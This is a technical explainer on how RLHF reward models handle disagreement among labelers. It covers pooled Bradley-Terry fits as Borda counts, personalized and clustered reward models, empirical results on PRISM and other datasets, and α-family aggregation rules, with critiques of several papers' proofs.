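# Personalized reward models and preference aggregation in RLHF when labelers disagree

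## How one pooled reward model handles disagreement among labelers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Labelers, often crowdworkers, compare responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Developers usually fit one pooled reward model to all the labelers' comparisons. When labelers want different things, the pooled model still gives each response a single score, so it resolves their disagreement by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule. Researchers have proposed two alternatives: personalized reward models, each fit to one labeler or group, and explicit aggregation rules, which are formulas that combine many people's rewards or opinions into one.

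Labelers of preference data often disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts differed on 50.1% of the pairs, which presumably includes pairs that only one of them called a tie.

### Where the labelers' identities drop out

Training begins with a labeler choosing between two responses to a prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, describes the record used to fit the reward model, which contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The record doesn't identify the labeler. Some datasets remove that information even earlier. HelpSteer2, as *Whose Gold?* notes, is released with aggregated scores and no labeler identities, so nobody can check who disagreed with whom.

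The fit then rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of 0 means that $y$ wins 50% of the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Fitting adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of labelers pick $y$, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41, whether the labelers all lean slightly towards $y$ or split into two camps with firm, opposite preferences. The model can only treat conflicting choices as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the labeler's identity a "hidden context" because it affects the judgment but the reward model never receives it.

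Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the policy) to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum, each response has a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ grows as developers weaken the penalty. When $\beta$ is large, even a small error in the pooled rewards can change the model's behaviour a lot.

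### The pooled fit is a Borda count

If a pooled reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and can score each response independently, it ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random labeler prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century.

The proof is short. Take one prompt, differentiate the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $r(y)$ and set the result to zero. This gives

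$$\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))] = \mathbb{E}_z[P(y \succ z)],$$

where $z$ is the random alternative. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$, and it rises as $r(y)$ rises because $\sigma$ is an increasing function. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, and the other way round.

Ernst Zermelo published this identity in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957. They all assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had produced the data. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the form closest to the one above, which drops that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, where dropping the assumption matters most because it is nearly always false.

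Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a pooled reward model favours red even though three of the five people put blue first. They find this counterintuitive, but one could defend the result on the grounds that red is nobody's last choice, while blue is last for two people.

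The result is harder to defend when someone adds a slightly worse paraphrase of blue, which all five people rank immediately below blue itself. Blue now has 11 wins and red has 9, so blue becomes the winner even though nobody has changed their opinion of red or blue. Language models routinely produce such near-duplicates because their samples cluster around a few ways of answering, so the ranking depends partly on which responses the developers happened to sample.

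### What happens to strong preferences

A Borda score counts a response's wins. The strength of a labeler's preference affects the score only weakly, by changing the chance of a noisy choice. Suppose 70% of labelers favour response A by a reward gap of 1, and 30% favour response B by a gap of 4.

| Labelers | Share | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 70% | +1 | 73.1% |
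| Intense minority | 30% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.5 (average) | 51.7% |

A wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of comparisons, so the pooled model gives A the higher reward, by about 0.07. But B's average reward is higher by 0.5. More data would not help, because a population in which every labeler prefers A by 0.07 would produce the same 51.7%, and there A really is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labelers choose without noise, no deterministic procedure that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ordering by average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses the same failure by trying to recover the average from how long each labeler took to decide.

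Policy optimization can then amplify the mistake. At $\beta = 50$, a reward gap of 0.07 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 33.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need the money. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that stronger preferences should always win. They prove that if disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the pooled ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ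 when particular responses divide people, as mentions of the Pell Grant do.

The ideal fit would at least give a contested pair a small reward gap, but actual reward models often do not. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models gave contested pairs about as large a gap as pairs on which labelers agreed, even when the training data included every labeler's verdict. Pooling therefore works somewhat less well in practice than the Borda theorem suggests.

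### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every labeler prefers one response to another, a Borda count ranks the preferred response higher, because in each labeler's ranking it beats the other response and everything that response beats. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this minimal guarantee can fail when the reward model cannot score each response separately.

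They study linear rewards, where each response has numerical features, for instance from the inner layers of a language model, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The fit chooses one set of weights for all responses. Their example has two features and six responses: *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1), *c* at (0, 0), and near copies *a′* at (2 − ε, 1), *b′* at (1 − ε, 1) and *c′* at (−ε, ε/2), where ε is tiny. Two thirds of the labelers weight the features (1, 3), so from best to worst they rank *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*. The remaining third weight them (−1, 0) and rank *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. The pooled Bradley-Terry fit gives weights of roughly (0.47, 0), so *c* gets a reward of 0 and *c′* gets about −0.47ε. The fitted model therefore ranks *c* above *c′*, even though every labeler prefers *c′*.

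This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. The two camps disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs, and in most of those pairs the two items are far apart in feature space, so these pairs dominate the loss and determine the weights. The items in the one unanimous pair are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. An unrestricted fit would correct the ranking by raising the score of *c′*, but a linear fit can do so only by moving weight to the second feature, which would worsen its predictions for the distant pairs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a finite budget. Disagreement penalizes large weights, because every wide gap in scores contradicts some labelers, and the common or distant comparisons use up the budget.

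Changing the loss function does not remove the problem, because the theorem covers a broad class of convex losses. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the failure to moderately richer reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result also holds for transformers of fixed architecture. The linear analysis does not cover retraining the features along with the weights, which developers often do.

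Ge and colleagues propose their own fix, which builds a ranking from the top down. Each place goes to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, chosen from the responses that some set of reward weights could put there. The ranking never contradicts a unanimous preference. The method requires that a linear reward could reproduce each labeler's ranking, and they present it as theory, without testing it against existing RLHF methods. Two papers from late 2026 describe attempts at more practical methods.

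In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy let each response's reward deviate from the linear reward by a small amount of slack. A linear program finds the least total slack that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible without creating a cycle. A solution always exists, but the slack is fitted to particular responses and can't be applied to new ones. They therefore wrote a second program that also penalizes the linear part for its own mistakes, and they would deploy only the linear part. They also point out an incorrect parameter value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which is easy to correct and doesn't affect the weights of (1, 3) used above.

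The test used data from the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in group deliberation, where five people ranked four machine-written statements on each question. The linear part reversed 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences that the program had to preserve, while an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51%. On unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%, so these reversals do happen outside constructed examples, though rarely. The percentages cover pairs that the program used in fitting, and the Bradley-Terry fit was not optimized for this target, so the gap shows little about new responses.

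Hollender and Kraiczy, in the November 2026 version of their paper, change the data instead of the method. They prove that the ordinary linear fit respects unanimity, even on pairs that no labeler compared, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all have the same length. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling. Even coverage is harder to achieve and could require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. The fitted model can still contradict the majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should always follow the majority, because a rule that did would swing from one group's view to the other's as support passed 50%.

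### Pooling as a voting rule nobody chose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, that fitting one reward model to data from diverse people amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, have compared aggregation rules for decades. Conitzer and colleagues ask developers to state who gives feedback, in what form, and what rule is used to combine it.

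In their example, the same ballots elect a different option under each of three voting rules. Of the 23 voters, 4 rank the three options ABC, 4 rank them ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. Borda's rule elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, elects B.

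Halpern and colleagues make a similar complaint two years later, that pooling determines the tradeoffs between people's values while obscuring how it does so. They also point out that replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, which many developers treat as cleaning, changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's. Copeland's rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

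Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has worked well on tasks where labelers largely agree. On those tasks, the Bradley-Terry assumption that conflicting choices are noise is about right. Where labelers disagree, Borda's rule favours responses that most people find acceptable and no group strongly opposes, which is a reasonable goal for a single model with many users. The rule may also make responses bland, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links it to models that feel like "the safe average". Some criticisms from voting theory don't apply well to reward models. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that requiring a majority's first choice to win has no clear meaning for a reward model, because it scores responses rather than electing one. Arrow's theorem (1951) also shows that every rule for combining rankings has defects.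 A stronger criticism is that developers adopted Borda's rule without comparing it with any other.

Park, Liu and colleagues proposed alternatives to the pooled reward model in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, presented at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. They train a personalized reward model for each labeler or cluster of labelers, using learned features shared across all labelers to make up for scarce data. For developers who still want a single model, they combine the individual rewards with an explicit formula, or ask labelers for probabilities over the candidate responses and combine those. Because a labeler who knows the formula may exaggerate to pull the result their way, they add charges designed to make honest reporting each labeler's best choice.

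## Learning a reward model for each labeler or group

Because labelers share most of the model in Park and colleagues' proposal, only a few numbers have to be fitted for each person.

### Shared features and personal weights

In their first method, Algorithm 1, a neural network turns each prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a list of $k$ features, $\psi(x,y)$. This shared representation is the same for all labelers. Labeler $i$ also has a weight for each feature, and their reward is the weighted sum

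$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top \psi(x,y).$$

Suppose one feature tracks how detailed a response is. A labeler who likes detail gives it a positive weight and one who prefers brevity a negative weight, and the comparisons of both help the network learn to recognize detail. (Learned features rarely have such a tidy meaning.)

The algorithm fits the features and everyone's weights together by maximum likelihood, the same criterion as in the pooled fit:

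$$\max_{\psi,\,w_1,\dots,w_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(w_i^\top[\psi(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{+}) - \psi(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{-})]\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelers, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each, and $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the chosen and rejected responses. The formula differs from the pooled fit only in the subscript on $w_i$, so the method needs data that record who made each comparison.

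Sharing $\psi$ across labelers saves a lot of parameters. Suppose an existing language model represents each response by $d = 4096$ numbers, and $\psi$ is a linear map from those to $k = 10$ features. With 1,000 labelers, the shared model has 40,960 parameters for the map and 10,000 personal weights, about 51,000 in all. Separate linear reward models for each labeler would need 4.1 million in total.

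The next step is to train a policy for each labeler. Reinforcement learning tends to find responses whose reward the model overestimates, especially responses unlike any in the data. Park and colleagues therefore use pessimism. They keep every reward model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, call this set $\mathcal{R}$, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable member:

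$$\hat\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_i}[r_i(x,y)]\big).$$

The second term subtracts the reward of a fixed reference distribution $\mu_i$, because adding a constant to every reward would fit the data equally well.

For a newcomer, Algorithm 2 freezes the features and fits only their weights, 10 numbers in the example. This can work with little data, but only if the existing features capture what the newcomer cares about. If none of the original labelers cared about regional spelling, for example, the network may have no feature for it, and more comparisons from the newcomer won't create one.

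Later work has tried to make this step faster. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the shared part so that a single gradient step adapts it to a new user, whose reward is a weighted combination of two base reward functions. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, avoid refitting by giving a transformer some of the newcomer's choices as input and having it predict the next one. They prove that a transformer with one layer of linear attention can stay wrong about some people even with unlimited choices, and that adding response times removes the error. The proof concerns an architecture that must undo a curved relationship with a single linear map, so it doesn't support their broader claim that adaptation from binary choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers. Ordinary logistic regression on the newcomer's choices, which is essentially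 what Algorithm 2 does, recovers the right weights given enough varied comparisons.

### What more labelers can and cannot fix

Park and colleagues' main guarantee, Theorem 3.1, bounds how much reward a labeler loses because the algorithm had to estimate the rewards from limited data. For a linear representation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has the form

$$\text{loss}_i \lesssim C_i\sqrt{k\cdot\frac{dk+Nk}{Nn} + \frac{k}{n}}.$$

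The factor $C_i$ measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that a good policy for labeler $i$ would give. If the data contain nothing like those responses, $C_i$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

Inside the root, $dk + Nk$ is the number of parameters and $Nn$ is the total number of comparisons. The representation term, $dk^2/(Nn)$, shrinks as labelers join because they all help to learn the same features. The last term, $k/n$, is the error from fitting one labeler's $k$ personal weights to $n$ comparisons. It doesn't shrink as labelers join, because other people's choices don't reveal how much this labeler cares about each feature.

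With the numbers above, the representation contributes about $410/n$ and the personal weights about $110/n$. Ten times as many labelers would reduce the first term to about $41/n$ and leave the second unchanged. Separate linear models would have a term of about $4096/n$, so sharing the representation helps a good deal, but a labeler with only a few comparisons still gets a poor guarantee.

The bound is probably looser than necessary. The extra factor $k$ in front of the fraction also multiplies the personal weights, which leaves $k^2/n$ inside the square root even with unlimited labelers. Park and colleagues' lower bound, which no method can beat in the worst case, is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. The two differ by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or about 3 when $k = 10$, and the paper leaves open which is closer to the truth.

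### Small minorities

The extra factor $k$ comes from an assumption about how diverse the labelers are. The joint fit bounds the total error in predicted rewards across all labelers. Turning this into a bound on the error in the features requires enough labelers to put weight on each independent direction in feature space. Park and colleagues measure this by the smallest squared singular value of the matrix of all the weight vectors, which they assume is at least of order $N/k$.

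Suppose 990 of 1,000 labelers weight only the first of two features and the other 10 weight only the second, all with weights of 1. The squared singular values are then 990 and 10, while the assumption requires about 500. Using 10 in the proof would make the representation term roughly 50 times larger and its contribution to the bound about seven times larger. An error in the second feature would hardly affect the majority, who ignore it, but the other ten labelers depend on it entirely. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people whom a pooled model already serves worst.

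In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) examines when user diversity is needed. Kang studies a system that keeps collecting feedback while it serves users, and measures its regret, the total reward users lose because the system doesn't yet know their best response. If the users' weight vectors span the reward directions that could change which response is best, a simple greedy method has bounded regret, so the total loss stops growing. The number of past comparisons needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ also falls to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the vectors don't span those directions, regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class.

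This is less demanding than Park and colleagues' assumption in one respect, because directions that never affect the best response don't matter. It is also a condition on span, so ten labelers out of a thousand can satisfy it, although the loss before the system learns their preferences could still be large. But the theorem assumes that every user has a single best response that beats all others by a fixed margin. Kang defends this as a way of ignoring imperceptible differences. It is still a strong assumption for language models, which can usually word a good answer in many ways.

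*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) compared shared features with MaxMin-RLHF on simulated minorities. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. In a film-review task, both groups wanted concise text, but the minority also wanted it to be positive. In a task with school math problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score for the final model's responses.

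| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, possibly because a group with enough data of its own loses more than it gains by sharing features. I would not treat 15% as a precise threshold.

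The separate models' score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%. Extra data shouldn't lower the score, so chance differences between training runs are probably large.

Mukherjee and colleagues also state a bound in which every group's error shrinks with the total number of comparisons, whoever made them. As stated, this can't be right, because a group that contributed one comparison has revealed almost nothing about its own weights, however many comparisons the other groups add. Park and colleagues' $k/n$ term accounts for this.

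### Grouping labelers into clusters

Instead of learning individual weights, Park and colleagues' Algorithm 3 sorts labelers into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own reward model. It assigns each labeler to the cluster whose model makes their recorded choices most probable. The reward models and assignments are fitted together to maximize the likelihood of the choices, so nobody has to supply demographic labels or decide in advance what the groups have in common.

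The number of clusters sets a trade-off between bias and variance. It can range from one, which gives the pooled model, to the number of labelers, which gives each labeler a separate model. With few clusters, each model has plenty of data, but a labeler whose tastes fall between two clusters gets the wrong reward however much data is collected. Adding clusters reduces this bias but leaves fewer comparisons for each model. The bound for Algorithm 3 includes a term for how far a labeler differs from the rest of their cluster. Its statistical part also shrinks more slowly with the number of comparisons than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate of Algorithm 1.

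### The experiment with five labelers

Park and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a public dataset in which each comparison includes the worker's ID. They took the five workers with the most comparisons and sampled the same number from each, 5,373 for training and 1,238 for validation. They measured how often each reward model scored the chosen summary above the rejected one. The clustered version used two clusters.

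Park and colleagues built the reward models on two language models, GPT-J 6B and LLaMA3 8B, and tried two kinds of representation. For the "general" version, they froze the first 70% of the language model's layers and trained the rest. For the "linear" version, they froze the whole language model and trained only a final layer. With LLaMA3, the personalized and clustered models with general representations both beat the pooled model by statistically significant margins (p < 0.006). The personalized model did worse with linear representations than with general ones, and they conclude that personalization needs features trained for the purpose. No method scored much above 70%.

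The result supports the view that these five people had different, learnable tastes in summaries. The significance test used only three training runs per method, so it mainly rules out luck in training. Another five workers might differ less. More importantly, the experiment did not include labelers with little data, who are the reason for sharing features. Someone with 5,373 comparisons might do well with a model of their own. Park and colleagues also left out pessimism, which the policy's guarantees depend on, and compared reward models without training a personalized policy from them.

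### Results with hundreds of users

The PRISM dataset is a better test of learning from scarce data. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries judged responses to prompts that often touched on values. *PEBS* (2026) extracted 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 of them, or about 19 each. By the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, the error in a person's own weights would be about 17 times larger than for the Reddit workers. A pooled reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model correctly predicted 64.00% of the choices made by people outside its training data, only about three points more than one built on a half-billion-parameter model.

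The best-known reports of large gains from personalization on PRISM rest partly on a bug. LoRe (Bose and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the same structure as Algorithm 1, except that each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's released code formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Fixing the formatting lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model that LoRe started from. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues report that LoRe's authors confirmed the problem in correspondence.

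Eldagla and colleagues then measured how much personal weights improve accuracy. They split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation, so setting the deviations to zero gives a pooled model. Their main test used 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part beat the off-the-shelf reward model by 3 percentage points. The personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. They found no reliable gain from personal deviations on PRISM either.

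Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because there was no gain even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. The researchers also froze the shared part of the model and fitted deviations for 60 unseen users. With five comparisons per user, this lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the difference shrank to zero with more comparisons.

A method that could not detect personal tastes would give the same result, so they tested theirs on simulated users with opposed tastes. A single shared direction predicted 52% of those users' choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. The method also found an artificial preference they planted in the PRISM data. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the features don't express. All the features came from one frozen reward model, and frozen features also did worse in Park and colleagues' experiment. None of these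 studies combined retrained features with hundreds of users, which would be the natural next test.

Other methods look more promising. *P-GenRM* (2026) has a language model write several scoring schemes suited to the user and combines the resulting scores. It beat every baseline, including a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the whole population, on PRISM and on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. This is compatible with the null result, because a written description of someone's tastes can use knowledge that a short list of weights cannot. But results across the field are mixed. Kang cites work by Rezk and colleagues (2025) in which models without personalization often matched or beat personalized ones.

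General ability alone doesn't make a reward model good at predicting individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested this, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three domains. Within one family of reward models, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter version in every domain.

### The case for and against personalization

A position paper at ICML 2026, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling people's preferences optimizes for an average user who may not exist and hides how preferences depend on context. It also lists manipulation, filter bubbles and value lock-in as serious risks of personalization.

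These risks arise because a personalized reward model learns what one person chooses, which may not be what is true or good for them. If someone reliably prefers reckless medical advice or answers that agree with their politics, a model that predicts their choices well will reward those answers. Pooling data from people with opposing preferences would partly cancel this out, but it does not protect against tastes that most labelers share, which may include a liking for flattery.

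Developers could respond by personalizing only qualities such as length and tone, while a common reward model handles accuracy and dangerous requests. That requires knowing what the personal weights control, but learned features come without labels. Eldagla and colleagues tried to identify directions in feature space for concepts such as fluency and repetition, using example texts written by a language model. When a second language model wrote the examples from the same prompts, the direction for repetition pointed the opposite way. A developer who used this technique to check whether a user's weights reward flattery could get a different answer depending on which model wrote the examples.

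Lock-in may be easier to reduce. Sun and colleagues point out that people's preferences change with experience, and a system that infers them from recent choices can adapt without retraining. It would adapt just as readily to changes caused by the model's own answers, so this does little to prevent manipulation.

The benefits also depend on the method. With linear weights on frozen features, the common part of the model alone predicted people's choices on PRISM and Community Alignment just as well, so developers have little reason to accept any of these risks for that method.

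## Combining labelers' rewards or opinions into one objective

If every labeler has a personalized reward model, developers must train and serve many policies, which Park and colleagues concede may be impractical. They also suggest that a regulator might one day require a single model for everyone. Their second group of methods therefore combines the labelers' preferences into one objective before training the policy.

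Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: no single person dictates the result, a unanimous preference carries over to the group, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Park and colleagues avoid this limit by combining real-valued rewards instead of rankings, since rewards also express how much better one response is than another.

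Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds even with numerical rewards if each person's scale has its own zero and unit. Any rule that uses numerical rewards to escape the theorem therefore relies on interpersonal comparison, a judgment that a reward of a given size means the same for one person as for another.

### The α rules and their axioms

If $r_i$ is labeler $i$'s reward for a response and there are $N$ labelers, Park and colleagues give the response a combined reward of

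$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

and use the ordinary average when α = 0. Very negative values of α bring the result close to the lowest reward, and very positive values bring it close to the highest. For two labelers with rewards of 0 and 2, the combined reward is 0.57 at α = −1, 1 at α = 0 and 1.43 at α = 1.

They justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory:

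- **Monotonicity:** raising one labeler's reward improves the result.
- **Symmetry:** it doesn't matter which labeler has which reward.
- **Continuity:** small changes in rewards don't cause jumps.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents:** a labeler who gets the same reward from two responses has no influence on the choice between them.
- **The Pigou-Dalton principle:** moving reward from a better-off labeler to a worse-off one, so that the gap narrows, is an improvement.
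- **Translation independence:** adding constants to the rewards doesn't change the ranking.

Park and colleagues state that only these rules, and increasing transformations of them, satisfy all six, but some of these rules do not. When α is above 0, the rule prefers rewards of (0, 2) to (1, 1), as the value of 1.43 above shows, which violates the Pigou-Dalton principle. At α = 0 the two are tied.

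Translation independence, as printed, allows a different constant for each labeler, but for any α other than 0 the rule satisfies it only when everyone's rewards shift by the same amount. No rule could satisfy all the printed axioms. Pigou-Dalton ranks (1, 1) above (0, 2). Under translation independence, that ranking must hold after adding 1 to the first labeler's rewards and subtracting 1 from the second's, so (2, 0) ranks above (1, 1) and therefore above (0, 2). But symmetry requires (2, 0) and (0, 2) to rank equally. If translation independence covers only common shifts, the contradiction disappears and the rules with negative α satisfy the whole list.

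One benefit of monotonicity is that the combined reward favours one response over another whenever every labeler's learned reward does. A pooled linear fit can reverse such a unanimous preference, as in the example from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Averaging the two camps' weights in that example instead gives (1/3, 2), which ranks *c′* above *c*, as everyone wants. The guarantee covers only the learned rewards, which may still misrepresent what the labelers want.

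### Rewards without a common zero

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Adding 3 to all of one labeler's rewards changes none of that labeler's choices, so comparisons can't reveal the zero point of their rewards, however many are collected. For any α other than 0, the combined ranking can depend on that zero point.

Suppose response A gives three labelers rewards of (2, 2, −1) and response B gives them (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). If we add 3 to both of the third labeler's rewards, that labeler still prefers B by 1.8 and picks it 86% of the time.

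| Third labeler's rewards for A and B | α | Combined reward of A | Combined reward of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0.8 | −1 | 0.00 | 0.80 | B |
| 2 and 3.8 | −1 | 2.00 | 1.18 | A |
| −1 and 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | A |

At α = −1 the rule gives the most weight to whoever is worst off, which in the first row is the third labeler under A. After the shift, that labeler is no worse off than anyone else, so the rule no longer gives them extra weight. At α = 0 the shift adds the same amount to both responses' averages, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

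The average still requires a common unit. A labeler who answers consistently gets larger gaps between fitted rewards than one with the same tastes who answers carelessly, and so has more influence on the average. But a common unit is a weaker assumption than a common zero, so α = 0 is by far the safest member of the family.

In Park and colleagues' model, the zero point of each labeler's rewards depends on the learned features. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the features of every response adds $w_i^\top v$ to all of labeler $i$'s rewards. The differences between rewards stay the same, so the model fits the data equally well. Unless the form of the network rules out such shifts, which labelers count as badly off can depend on accidents of training.

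One remedy is to subtract each labeler's lowest reward, which Park and colleagues mention in a remark but don't adopt. With only A and B available, A wins at α = −1. Adding a response C with rewards of (−2.2, −2.2, 0) lowers the minimum for the first two labelers. That makes them look better off under both A and B, and B wins. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, so the group's choice between them depends on a third option, which Arrow's last condition forbids. Developers could instead set everyone's zero at some reference response, such as a refusal to answer, but they would have to assume that a refusal is equally bad for everyone.

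The missing zero also breaks the proof of Theorem 4.1, the main guarantee for the combined objective. The theorem concerns Algorithm 4, which learns individual rewards as before and then trains one policy, with pessimism, on their combination. It bounds the loss in combined reward at roughly the rate for a personalized policy. In the version dated April 30, 2024, the proof relies on a constant $C_\alpha$, defined for α ≠ 0 as the largest value of

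$$\frac{\big|(e^{\alpha x}-e^{\alpha y})-(e^{\alpha z}-e^{\alpha w})\big|}{|\alpha|\,\big|(x-y)-(z-w)\big|}$$

over all rewards in the allowed range. Park and colleagues state that it is finite. Take $x, y, z, w$ = 1, 0, 2, 1. Both gaps equal 1, so the denominator is zero, but the numerator is $(e^\alpha-1)^2$, which is positive. The constant is therefore infinite. (If the allowed range is narrower, smaller numbers in the same pattern give the same result.) The step tries to bound errors in exponentials of rewards by errors in reward gaps, but the exponentials also depend on the zero.

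This step works at α = 0. For other values of α, a different proof might work if the model fixes every labeler's zero, as a linear map of given features with no shifts does, but no proof can work if the model is flexible enough to include both versions of the third labeler. The two versions would produce the same data, yet the rule would require a different response for each.

Theorem 4.2 gives the combined objective the same lower bound as a personalized policy, of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, regardless of the number of labelers. This bound looks too strong at α = 0, where averaging should partly cancel independent errors in the labelers' weights.

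### Pooling probabilities instead of rewards

Park and colleagues' other approach doesn't need reward models. Each labeler gives a probabilistic opinion, a set of probabilities over the candidate responses that expresses how much they like each one. The opinion pooling rule gives response $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

or to the geometric mean of the labelers' probabilities when α = 0. Suppose one labeler reports (0.6, 0.4) for two responses and two others report (0.2, 0.8).

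| α | Pooled probability of the first response |
|---|---|
| −∞ | 33.3% |
| −1 | 30.0% |
| 0 | 31.2% |
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 35.6% |
| ∞ | 42.9% |

α has little effect here until it becomes large. The probability also falls before it rises, so increasing α doesn't move the result steadily from one camp towards the other.

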